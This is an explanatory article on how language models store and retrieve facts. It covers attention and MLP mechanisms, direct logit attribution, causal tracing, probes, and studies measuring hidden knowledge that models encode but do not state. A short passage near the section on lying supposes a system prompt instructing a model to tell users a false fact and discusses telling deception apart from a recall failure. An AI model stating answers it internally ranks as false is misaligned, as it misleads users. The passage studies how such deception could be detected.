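# How hidden representations influence whether a language model states what it knows

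## How a language model stores a fact and turns it into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT use these probabilities to pick the next piece, add it to the text, and run the network again on the longer text. Training on very large collections of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit the text well. In the process, the weights come to hold facts. For example, a capable model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" returns "basketball", although that word isn't in the prompt. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts that a user supplies in the prompt.

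A model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to state it. It may complete the sentence about Jordan correctly, but give a wrong answer or say it doesn't know when the wording changes or the user insists the answer is baseball. The model computes its answer in many steps, and the fact can be lost at several of them. Most of what is known about where this happens comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that describes the calculations inside neural networks.

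### From the question to the next token

When someone asks a language model "What sport does Michael Jordan play?", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are usually separate tokens, and rarer names break into more pieces. A lookup table then supplies a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token.

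Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The answer begins after the last token of the input, so the hidden states at that token's position affect the output most. In a chat system, the last token is often a formatting marker that opens the assistant's turn.

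Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first kind, attention heads, carries information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, and transforms the result with a matrix. Information flows only forward through the text, so in "What sport does Michael Jordan play", the position of "Jordan" can receive information from "What sport does Michael" but not from "play".

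Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the layer as a key-value memory. In this interpretation, the first matrix holds the keys, which are patterns to match, and the second holds the values, which are the vectors to add when a pattern matches.

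*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of the Jordan example. An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There the input matrix of an MLP layer responds strongly because both names are present, and the nonlinear function suppresses weak, spurious matches. The output matrix then adds vectors that stand for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and a later attention head carries this information to the last position. Beckmann gives every concept its own neuron to keep the explanation readable, but real networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them.

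The heads and MLP layers never replace a hidden state outright. They add to it. If *x* is the starting vector at a position, and *a* and *m* stand for the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP layer in each of *L* layers, the final hidden state is

*h* = *x* + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + *a*₂ + *m*₂ + … + *a*_L + *m*_L

This running sum is the residual stream. A component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding something that points the opposite way.

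After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of *h* with that vector. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

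### Which component tipped the answer

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to every logit changes no probability. To find out why a model wrote "baseball" when it should have written "basketball", we therefore look at the gap between the two logits. Subtracting the unembedding vector of "baseball" from that of "basketball" gives the readout direction for the pair, and the gap equals the dot product of *h* with this direction.

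Because *h* is a sum, the gap is a sum too, with one term for each component:

logit(basketball) − logit(baseball) = Σ *c* · (*u*_basketball − *u*_baseball)

Here *c* runs over the starting vector and the output of every head and MLP layer. Splitting a logit this way is called direct logit attribution. The split is slightly approximate because models rescale *h* just before the unembedding, and the method treats the scale as a constant.

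A toy model with three-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. The unembedding vector of "basketball" is (2, 0, 1) and that of "baseball" is (0, 2, 1), so the readout direction, which is their difference, is (2, −2, 0). Baseball is a plausible competing answer because Jordan played in the minor leagues in 1994. The hidden state at the last position starts at (0, 0.5, 1). An attention head adds (1.5, 0, 0.5), and then an MLP layer adds (0, 2, 1).

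| Stage | Hidden state | Logit, basketball | Logit, baseball | Difference | Probability of basketball between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| After the attention head | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.5 | +2 | 88% |
| After the MLP layer | (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 5.5 | 7.5 | −2 | 12% |

The head adds 3 to the difference between the two logits, which changes the answer to "basketball", and the MLP layer then subtracts 4, which changes it back. The final answer is wrong even though the logit of "basketball" is higher at the end than at any earlier point. The head's contribution is also still in the hidden state, as the 1.5 in the first coordinate. The third coordinate raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

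Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. A component may write something that affects the logits only through a later component that reads it. The sum above assigns that whole effect to the later component.

### The three-step account of factual recall

The standard account of how the fact gets into this sum dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes a factual sentence. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the noisy run but restored one hidden state from the clean run, at one position and one layer, and let the remaining layers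 compute as usual. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures the causal effect of that state.

This procedure is an instance of activation patching, which means copying a hidden state, or part of one, from one run of the model into another. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

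In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information about the subject and the relation reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Using GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation ("plays the sport of"), lowered the probability by 35 to 45% when done in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's information does, regardless of word order.

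Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's position holds by applying the unembedding to hidden states from intermediate layers as if they came from the final layer, a technique known as the logit lens. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at the last subject position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

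The remaining step is extraction. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token when viewed through the logit lens. The same was true of MLP outputs in 31.3% of queries. In the subject's hidden state, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads do more than copy it.

In this account, MLP layers enrich the hidden state at "Jordan" with many associations, including basketball, the Bulls and the NBA. The last token receives the relation, which is that the question concerns a sport. Later attention heads use the relation to extract "basketball" from the enriched state. The two studies disagree about where the enrichment happens. Meng and colleagues place it in the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues attribute more of it to the early ones. Some of the later evidence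 depends on the logit lens, which only approximates what a hidden state contains and is least accurate in early layers. It may miss a fact that is present in a form the unembedding does not yet translate.

### What later work has revised

The extraction step is less selective than it first appeared. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used direct logit attribution on Pythia-2.8b and found several independent contributions to the output at the last position. Some heads read almost only from the subject and promote its attributes whether or not they are relevant to the question. For example, such a head promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read from the relation and promote many countries, or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also promote answers of the right type.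 The correct answer gets the highest total because all of these contributions promote it. Wrong answers also receive some support on every query, so the model ranks the correct answer first only if its total is higher than theirs.

There is less support for the idea that a fact is stored in one place in the network. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first froze the subject's hidden state at successive layers, starting from the bottom of the network, until the frozen state was enough to produce the right answer. On average, this happened around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the real subject (such as Angela Merkel) while the skipped layers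 received the hidden states of a different subject (such as Bill Gates).

Recall almost always needed several layers, though it could skip at least one layer along the way in 33.1% of the Llama cases and 78.6% of the Qwen cases. For about four in five facts, a separate, deeper set of layers could also recall the fact. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They also concede that the model may never use the backup routes in an ordinary run, since the search found them only by intervening.

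Redundancy of this kind would help explain why researchers could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, had located it. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* recounts these experiments. In Hochman and colleagues' interpretation, an edit works if it changes any step that the computation has to pass through, even if the fact is not stored there.

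Architecture may also matter. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested each model on 100 facts. Patching experiments again pointed to the early MLP layers in small GPT and Llama models, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers had the larger effect. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Holding the Qwen models' attention outputs at their corrupted values changed little, and only a cruder test that set the outputs to zero supported the patching result.

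These findings still support the three-step outline: the model enriches its representation of the subject, the relation reaches the last token, and attention extracts the answer. They don't support the idea that a fact is stored at a single site. The measurements come from open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Readable is not the same as used

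Patching changes a hidden state, while the logit lens only reads one. The field's other tools also either change hidden states or read them, and how much a result can prove depends on which kind of tool produced it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. For example, one could collect the hidden states at the last token of each name for several hundred athletes and train a probe to tell basketball players from baseball players. If the probe succeeds on athletes outside its training data, the hidden states contain the sport in a form that a simple classifier can detect. But the model may not use that information. In the toy example, a probe could read the third coordinate perfectly, even though that coordinate has no influence on the choice between the two sports. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues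 (2026) warn in general terms against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network.

Probes find only what the researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that avoids this limit by learning its own set of features, called latents, and reconstructing each hidden state from the few that are active. One latent might be active on text about basketball, another on French verbs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that sparse features are useful because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, while the features are frequently easier to interpret. But the label on a latent is a human guess, and the reconstruction loses information. Ameisen and colleagues built a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a model's MLP layers. When their best version replaced those layers in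 an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore checked the mechanisms they found by perturbing the original model.

Steering perturbs the hidden states by adding a chosen vector while the model runs, such as one that points from "baseball" towards "basketball", to see how the output changes. A different answer shows that the direction can influence what the model writes, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use, because a large enough vector pushes the hidden state outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs. Ferrando and colleagues raise the same worry about experiments that overwrite activations with zeros or noise.

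Patching from one real prompt into another is safer in this respect, since the copied values do occur in practice. Google DeepMind patched between prompts about athletes who play different sports and measured the effect on the logit difference between those sports. Using the difference cancels much of what the prompts have in common. But a whole hidden state carries the name, the sport and much else, so a successful patch does not show which part caused the effect. A patch that has no effect also proves little, because other components may compensate.

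In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both whether information can be read from the hidden states and whether the model uses it, in the same layers of Qwen-2.5-3B. They used questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They took the difference between the hidden states for two countries at the last token and removed the part that, by their estimate, encoded the continent. This left a direction that marks which country the question names. At each layer they reversed the hidden state along this direction and compared the result with random changes of the same size.

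The request was readable in early layers, but reversing it had no effect until later layers, while the information about the continent was still forming. Other models did not clearly show the same pattern. In a related test with two countries per question, Gemma's profile was partly similar, and Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the request mattered. Wei and colleagues also estimated the continent information from just six countries, so their measure captures at most part of it. Still, the Qwen result is enough to rule out the common assumption that if a probe finds a fact or a request at a layer, the answer depends on it at that layer.

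### Where a stored fact can be lost

On this picture, a fact that the weights hold can fail to become the answer in four ways.

A question may fail to retrieve a fact stored in the weights. If an unusual wording or an obscure form of the name does not produce the pattern that the MLP layers match, those layers add nothing about basketball. In the toy example, the attention head would then have no information about basketball to carry, and the difference would remain at −1.

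An internal signal called a gate may block an available fact from reaching the answer, depending on the signal's value. One candidate is a default "can't answer" circuit, which the recognition of a familiar name normally switches off. In that case, "basketball" competes with the first word of a refusal rather than with another sport.

Another component may outweigh the attention head's contribution. In the last row of the table, the head still adds +3, but another component adds −4. A prompt that calls Jordan a baseball player, or a user who insists that he is one, could produce a contribution like this.

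The fact may also fail to affect the output at the final readout. The hidden state at the last position may distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but along a direction that the unembedding does not turn into a difference between their logits, as with the third coordinate of the toy model. A score computed from hidden states could then identify the right answer when the output probabilities do not. Researchers call this hidden knowledge.

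## What it means for a model to know a fact it does not state

To find out whether a model knows a fact it doesn't state, we need a test other than whether the model states it. Early researchers instead counted a fact as known if the model correctly completed a single sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may complete this sentence with "Berlin" but name Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A single completion, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows.

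Philosophers have stricter definitions, and Fierro and colleagues translate five of them for language models. One requires the model to be highly confident in the fact and everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it. Another requires a justification. Both are hard to apply, because nobody can check everything that follows from a fact and researchers don't agree on what would count as a model's justification. Two later studies use narrower definitions that a program can check on thousands of questions. One defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and the other as the ability to give the right answer however the question is worded.

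### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, begin with a question, its correct answers (including paraphrases) and a set of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring function uses information from the model to give each answer a number. They then form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and define *K* as the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

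*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. When a question about a fact can be phrased in several ways, *K* is the average over all the phrasings. A *K* of 1 means the model knows the fact perfectly, according to that score.

Suppose the question is "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" and there are five candidate answers, with these invented scores:

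| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | no | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| basketball | yes | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| tennis | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| NBA basketball | yes | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| football | no | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. By token probability, "basketball" ranks above "tennis" and "football" but below "baseball", while "NBA basketball" ranks above only "football". The correct answer ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so *K* = 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so *K* = 1, which means that by this score the same model knows the fact perfectly.

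Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. They tested three external scores. The first is the probability of generating the answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities, which tends to penalise long answers. The second corrects that probability for length. The third, P(True), measures how strongly the model favours the label "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

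One real example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs. P(True) did so in five, and gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

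However, the probe's highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses". With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the probe would have classified every answer as wrong, including the correct ones. *K* depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect knowledge in this sense even if its internal representations don't strongly indicate that the right answer is true.

### How much hidden knowledge the ranking test finds

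Gekhman and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 questions for each model. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess, whereas a question asking for a capital city has only about 200 possible answers.

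They collected candidates by taking the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and then sampling 1,000 more answers at random. In 64% of cases the exact answer listed in the dataset was not among them, so they added it. A different model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled each candidate as right or wrong. They estimated its accuracy at more than 99% from a manual check of 1,080 labels.

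The internal score came from a linear probe that estimates the probability that a candidate answer is correct, using the hidden state the model computes from the question and answer together. The probe's training data came from 2,000 other questions, all of which the model could answer. For each question, the correct example was the model's greedy answer, and the incorrect example was a wrong answer sampled with extra randomness. Training on many questions the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows anything about the topic, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

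In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher *K* than any external score. The gap averaged 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if the best external score gave a *K* of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7. The best external score was always P(True), and Llama's gap is small because Llama could often verify an answer when prompted, even if it was unlikely to generate that answer.

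For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the questions where the model also gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck, because a random score would rank the right answer first about once in 21 questions if there were 20 wrong candidates, and more often if there were fewer. A single mislabelled candidate can also change whether the model counts as having perfect knowledge of a fact.

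Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the greedy answer to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the candidate with the highest token probability already gave 22.3%, so only 1.4 points of the improvement depended on hidden states. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3% using only the candidates the models did generate, so the probe also missed many correct answers among them.

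### Knowledge as answering in every form

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge by behaviour alone, so its test works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't read. The test distinguishes whether a model encodes a fact from whether it knows the fact.

One fact in the benchmark comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. In one version, the model continues the text. In the other, a question about the bassist follows the text, and the model answers it. The benchmark's passages have a median length of 100 words and don't contain the answer. They resemble what the model probably saw in training, so success suggests that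 the weights hold the fact.

To test knowledge, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the source text and ask for the bassist who helped form Love and Money, one in formal wording and one in conversational wording. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band that Paterson formed with the former members of Friends Again.

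The model answers each question eight times. If *c* of its answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, its grade is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The model encodes the fact if *g* > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and knows it if *g* > 0.5 on all four questions. Reproducing a fact once is enough to show that it is stored. The test for knowledge is stricter because robust knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question or which of the two names it contains.

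They use "thinking" to mean text that a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, but always test encoding without it. They use the results to sort each fact into one of five knowledge profiles. The last three columns give the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and one smaller open model.

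| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

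### How much the models encode but cannot recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. An automated pipeline built on Gemini-2.5-Pro drew the facts from Wikipedia and used web searches to reject ambiguous questions. Gemini-2.5-Pro also graded more than 4 million responses from 13 models. Using it as the grader could favour other Gemini models, although a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of the judgements in a sample.

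The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter (Gemini-3-Pro) to a third (GPT-5) of all the facts despite encoding them, so most of their errors weren't due to missing information.

The smaller Gemma3 models failed mainly because they hadn't stored the facts. As the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored many more facts but couldn't reliably recall all of them.

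The gap between storage and recall is wider for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers usually explained errors about obscure subjects as a failure to memorise. That explanation still fits the smallest models, in which the difference in encoding between rare and popular facts was much larger.

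Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74.0%. When the models could choose from four options instead of having to produce the answer, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts it did not encode. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, cutting GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly gives access to stored facts, though how it does so is a separate question.

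Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from their definitions, since encoding requires passing at least one of two tests and knowledge requires passing all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would meet the encoding requirement 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but the knowledge requirement only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The effect is smaller in practice because a model that passes one phrasing usually passes the other, but it still affects how we should read the main results. GPT-5 failed at least one knowledge question for about 35% of the facts it encoded, but failed a direct question for only 17%, so about half of its recall problem disappears if we don't require it to answer the reverse questions.

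### Encoded, known, stated and hidden

The two studies distinguish between "encoded", "known" and "hidden", which people often use interchangeably. Stating a fact is different from all three. A model states a fact when its answer to a particular question contains it.

These properties don't always occur together. By the four-question standard, a model that names Paterson as the bassist but can't name the band when given his name has stated a fact it doesn't know. A model can also know a fact by that standard and fail to state it when a user insists on something else. An encoded fact isn't necessarily hidden knowledge, because if a question fails to trigger recall, a probe that reads the hidden states may do no better than the output.

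The tests also differ in that the ranking test gives the model a proposed answer along with the question, while the four-question test requires it to produce the answer itself. Seeing "Volvo Buses" may bring out an association that the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" doesn't bring out alone. The ranking test therefore measures recognition, as multiple-choice questions do. This difference may be why a model can rank an answer first and still never generate it in 1,000 attempts.

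### Ignorance, guessing, inference and lying

It can be hard to distinguish a model that knows a fact but doesn't state it from one that doesn't know it. Suppose a model names the wrong author for an obscure novel, and a probe correctly predicts that the answer is wrong. This doesn't show that the model knew the right author, because the probe may have detected only that the title is unfamiliar. Gekhman and colleagues note that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one, which is the main reason they compare answers to the same question. A general signal of uncertainty about the novel would apply to every candidate author, so it couldn't rank the right one first.

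Lucky guesses create the opposite problem, because the model states a fact it doesn't know. Repeating the question catches guesses that vary, but some guesses are stable. A model asked for the original language of an unfamiliar book by someone with a French name may say "French" eight times out of eight and be right. Fierro and colleagues describe a check that removes the critical part of the question and discards the fact if the model still gets it right. If the model says "French" even with the title removed, it didn't need to know anything about the book.

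Inference is harder to separate from recall, because the model uses knowledge of other facts to reach the answer. Calderon and colleagues give a hypothetical example about the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that has never stored this fact could still deduce it from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that it hosted early gigs by new bands. No model had more than 3.2% of facts in the profile for such cases, inference without encoding, and some of those may be stored facts that the encoding tasks missed.

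In the ordinary sense, a person who lies takes a statement to be false and makes it in order to mislead. A gap in *K* between a model's hidden states and its output is at most evidence that the model takes its statement to be false. If a system prompt instructed a model to tell users that Jordan is a baseball player, the output probabilities would favour "baseball", while a probe might still rank "basketball" first. The scores would look much like those for the Volvo B58, where nobody instructed the model to say anything false and a better-known engine had the same name. To establish an intent to mislead, we would need evidence about why the model produced the false answer, such as whether the answer changes when there is nothing to gain from deception.

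### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A trained probe is a second model, so it could contain knowledge that the language model lacks. *Inside-Out* rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which the probe learns the test answers from its own training data. The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 questions, and Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test facts, so the training data couldn't have taught it, for example, who makes the B58.

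The probe could still have learned general patterns that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In its training data, the correct examples were the model's own greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness, so the two groups may have differed in style as well as in truth. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that the surface features of answers and the model's own output scores account for much of the evidence from probes. *Inside-Out* compares the probe with output scores but not with surface features.

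Probes may also detect how hard a question is, which any capable model could estimate. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The other model's hidden states generally worked about as well. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

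Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which the two models differed and found that a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. This advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics. Hidden states therefore contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but much of a probe's success has a more ordinary explanation.

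*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller benefit. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, and a model need not represent it. But neither this study nor *Masked by Consensus* used the ranking test, which involves choosing among several answers to one question. A measure of question difficulty can't help with that, even if it helps predict which questions a model will get right.

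*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on OLMo 2, a family of open models whose full training corpus is public. It compared facts that appear in the corpus with facts about events after its cutoff. If the probes supplied the knowledge themselves, they should do about as well on both. In tests without worked examples, linear probes scored 71–83% on the facts in the corpus and 51–64% on the later ones. For entities that appear only once in the corpus, the probes separated the classes with 84% success, although the models expressed only 54% of the facts.

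This supports the view that probes depend on what the model learned, but selection bias weakens the comparison. For the main analysis, Ye and colleagues kept only the later questions that all three model sizes got wrong on every attempt. They did this to exclude facts the models might have learned before the cutoff, and they acknowledge that it biases the sample towards questions the models fail.

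The choice of wrong answers also affects how far a probing result generalises. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that earlier evidence for truth signals in hidden states often came from unrealistic synthetic statements, which makes it less informative about errors in text that models write themselves. *Inside-Out* is stronger in this respect because its wrong answers came from the models under test. The probe probably did not supply the individual facts, but some of the 40% gap may reflect its training, because it learned from 2,000 pairs while the external scores received no training on correct and incorrect answers.

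### Whether a better prompt would be enough

Another objection is that the model has the knowledge but the knowledge isn't hidden. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but the study could test only three external scores. It also used only one phrasing of each question, and a different prompt might have closed the gap between internal and external scores without access to hidden states.

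Some of the study's own results suggest this. In every case, P(True), an external score that uses a different prompt, outperformed both scores based on generating the answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may often be encoded knowledge that the model can recall only in the right context. In their experiments, models produced many answers when given the passage preceding a fact but not when asked the question alone. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on English questions with longer answers, though this alone doesn't prove that the model had encoded those facts.

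Only some changes to the prompt help a model state what it knows, however. In WikiProfile, 104 statistical comparisons between formal and conversational phrasings of the question showed no significant effect. Models did better when given the passage that led up to the fact in training, a list of options or time to think. A user who doesn't know the answer can ask the model to think, but usually can't supply that passage or a list that is sure to include the right answer. These aids may also supply information. A 100-word passage about a band narrows down the possible bassists even if it never names one, so a correct completion isn't always pure recall.

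If a prompt gets the model to state the fact without giving it away, the weights must have held it. The objection is then about what "hidden" means, which matters because a fact that the model can state after thinking calls for a different remedy from one that only a probe can detect. Neither study applied both tests to the same facts, so we don't know how many of the answers that Gemma, Llama and Mistral never generated would have appeared if the models had been given a Wikipedia passage or time to think.

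## Stored facts that the question fails to reach

A language model's weights can hold a fact that a question fails to retrieve. Human memory can fail in a similar way. In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished between available memories, which a person has stored, and accessible memories, which the person can retrieve with the cues at hand. A word on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible. In a language model, a fact is available but not accessible when the weights hold it but the hidden states produced by the question's wording do not retrieve it.

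Calderon and colleagues showed with their WikiProfile benchmark that such failures are common. To find the cause, researchers take a question the model got wrong, change something that doesn't give the answer away, and check whether the model now gives the answer. They have supplied the first letter of the answer, let the model write some text before answering, and moved hidden states from one layer to another.

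### Words a model recognises but cannot name

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name the word described by each of 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They paraphrased the definitions so that a model couldn't simply match a memorised entry, and they accepted suitable synonyms.

A model failed an item only if it missed on all 21 attempts, one with greedy decoding and 20 with random sampling. A word with a 10% chance on each random draw would still be absent from all 20 draws 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so a failure means that the word is unlikely but not impossible. The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English items and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were designed to be harder.

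When the models failed to produce a word, they could usually pick it from four options. Failures in which they recognised the word outnumbered those in which they didn't by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. But recognition is weak evidence that a model has stored a word, since the definition may be enough to identify the best option. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with another real word that roughly fitted the definition, the models consistently chose the replacement in 28 to 41% of cases.

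The main test therefore offers no options. After a failure, the researchers asked again and gave the word's first letter (or first character, in Chinese) as a cue. Some words would appear in a second round of sampling anyway, so the researchers also repeated the original question without the cue, drawing 20 new samples. They call this the matched retry.

| Condition after 21 misses | English | Chinese |
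|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
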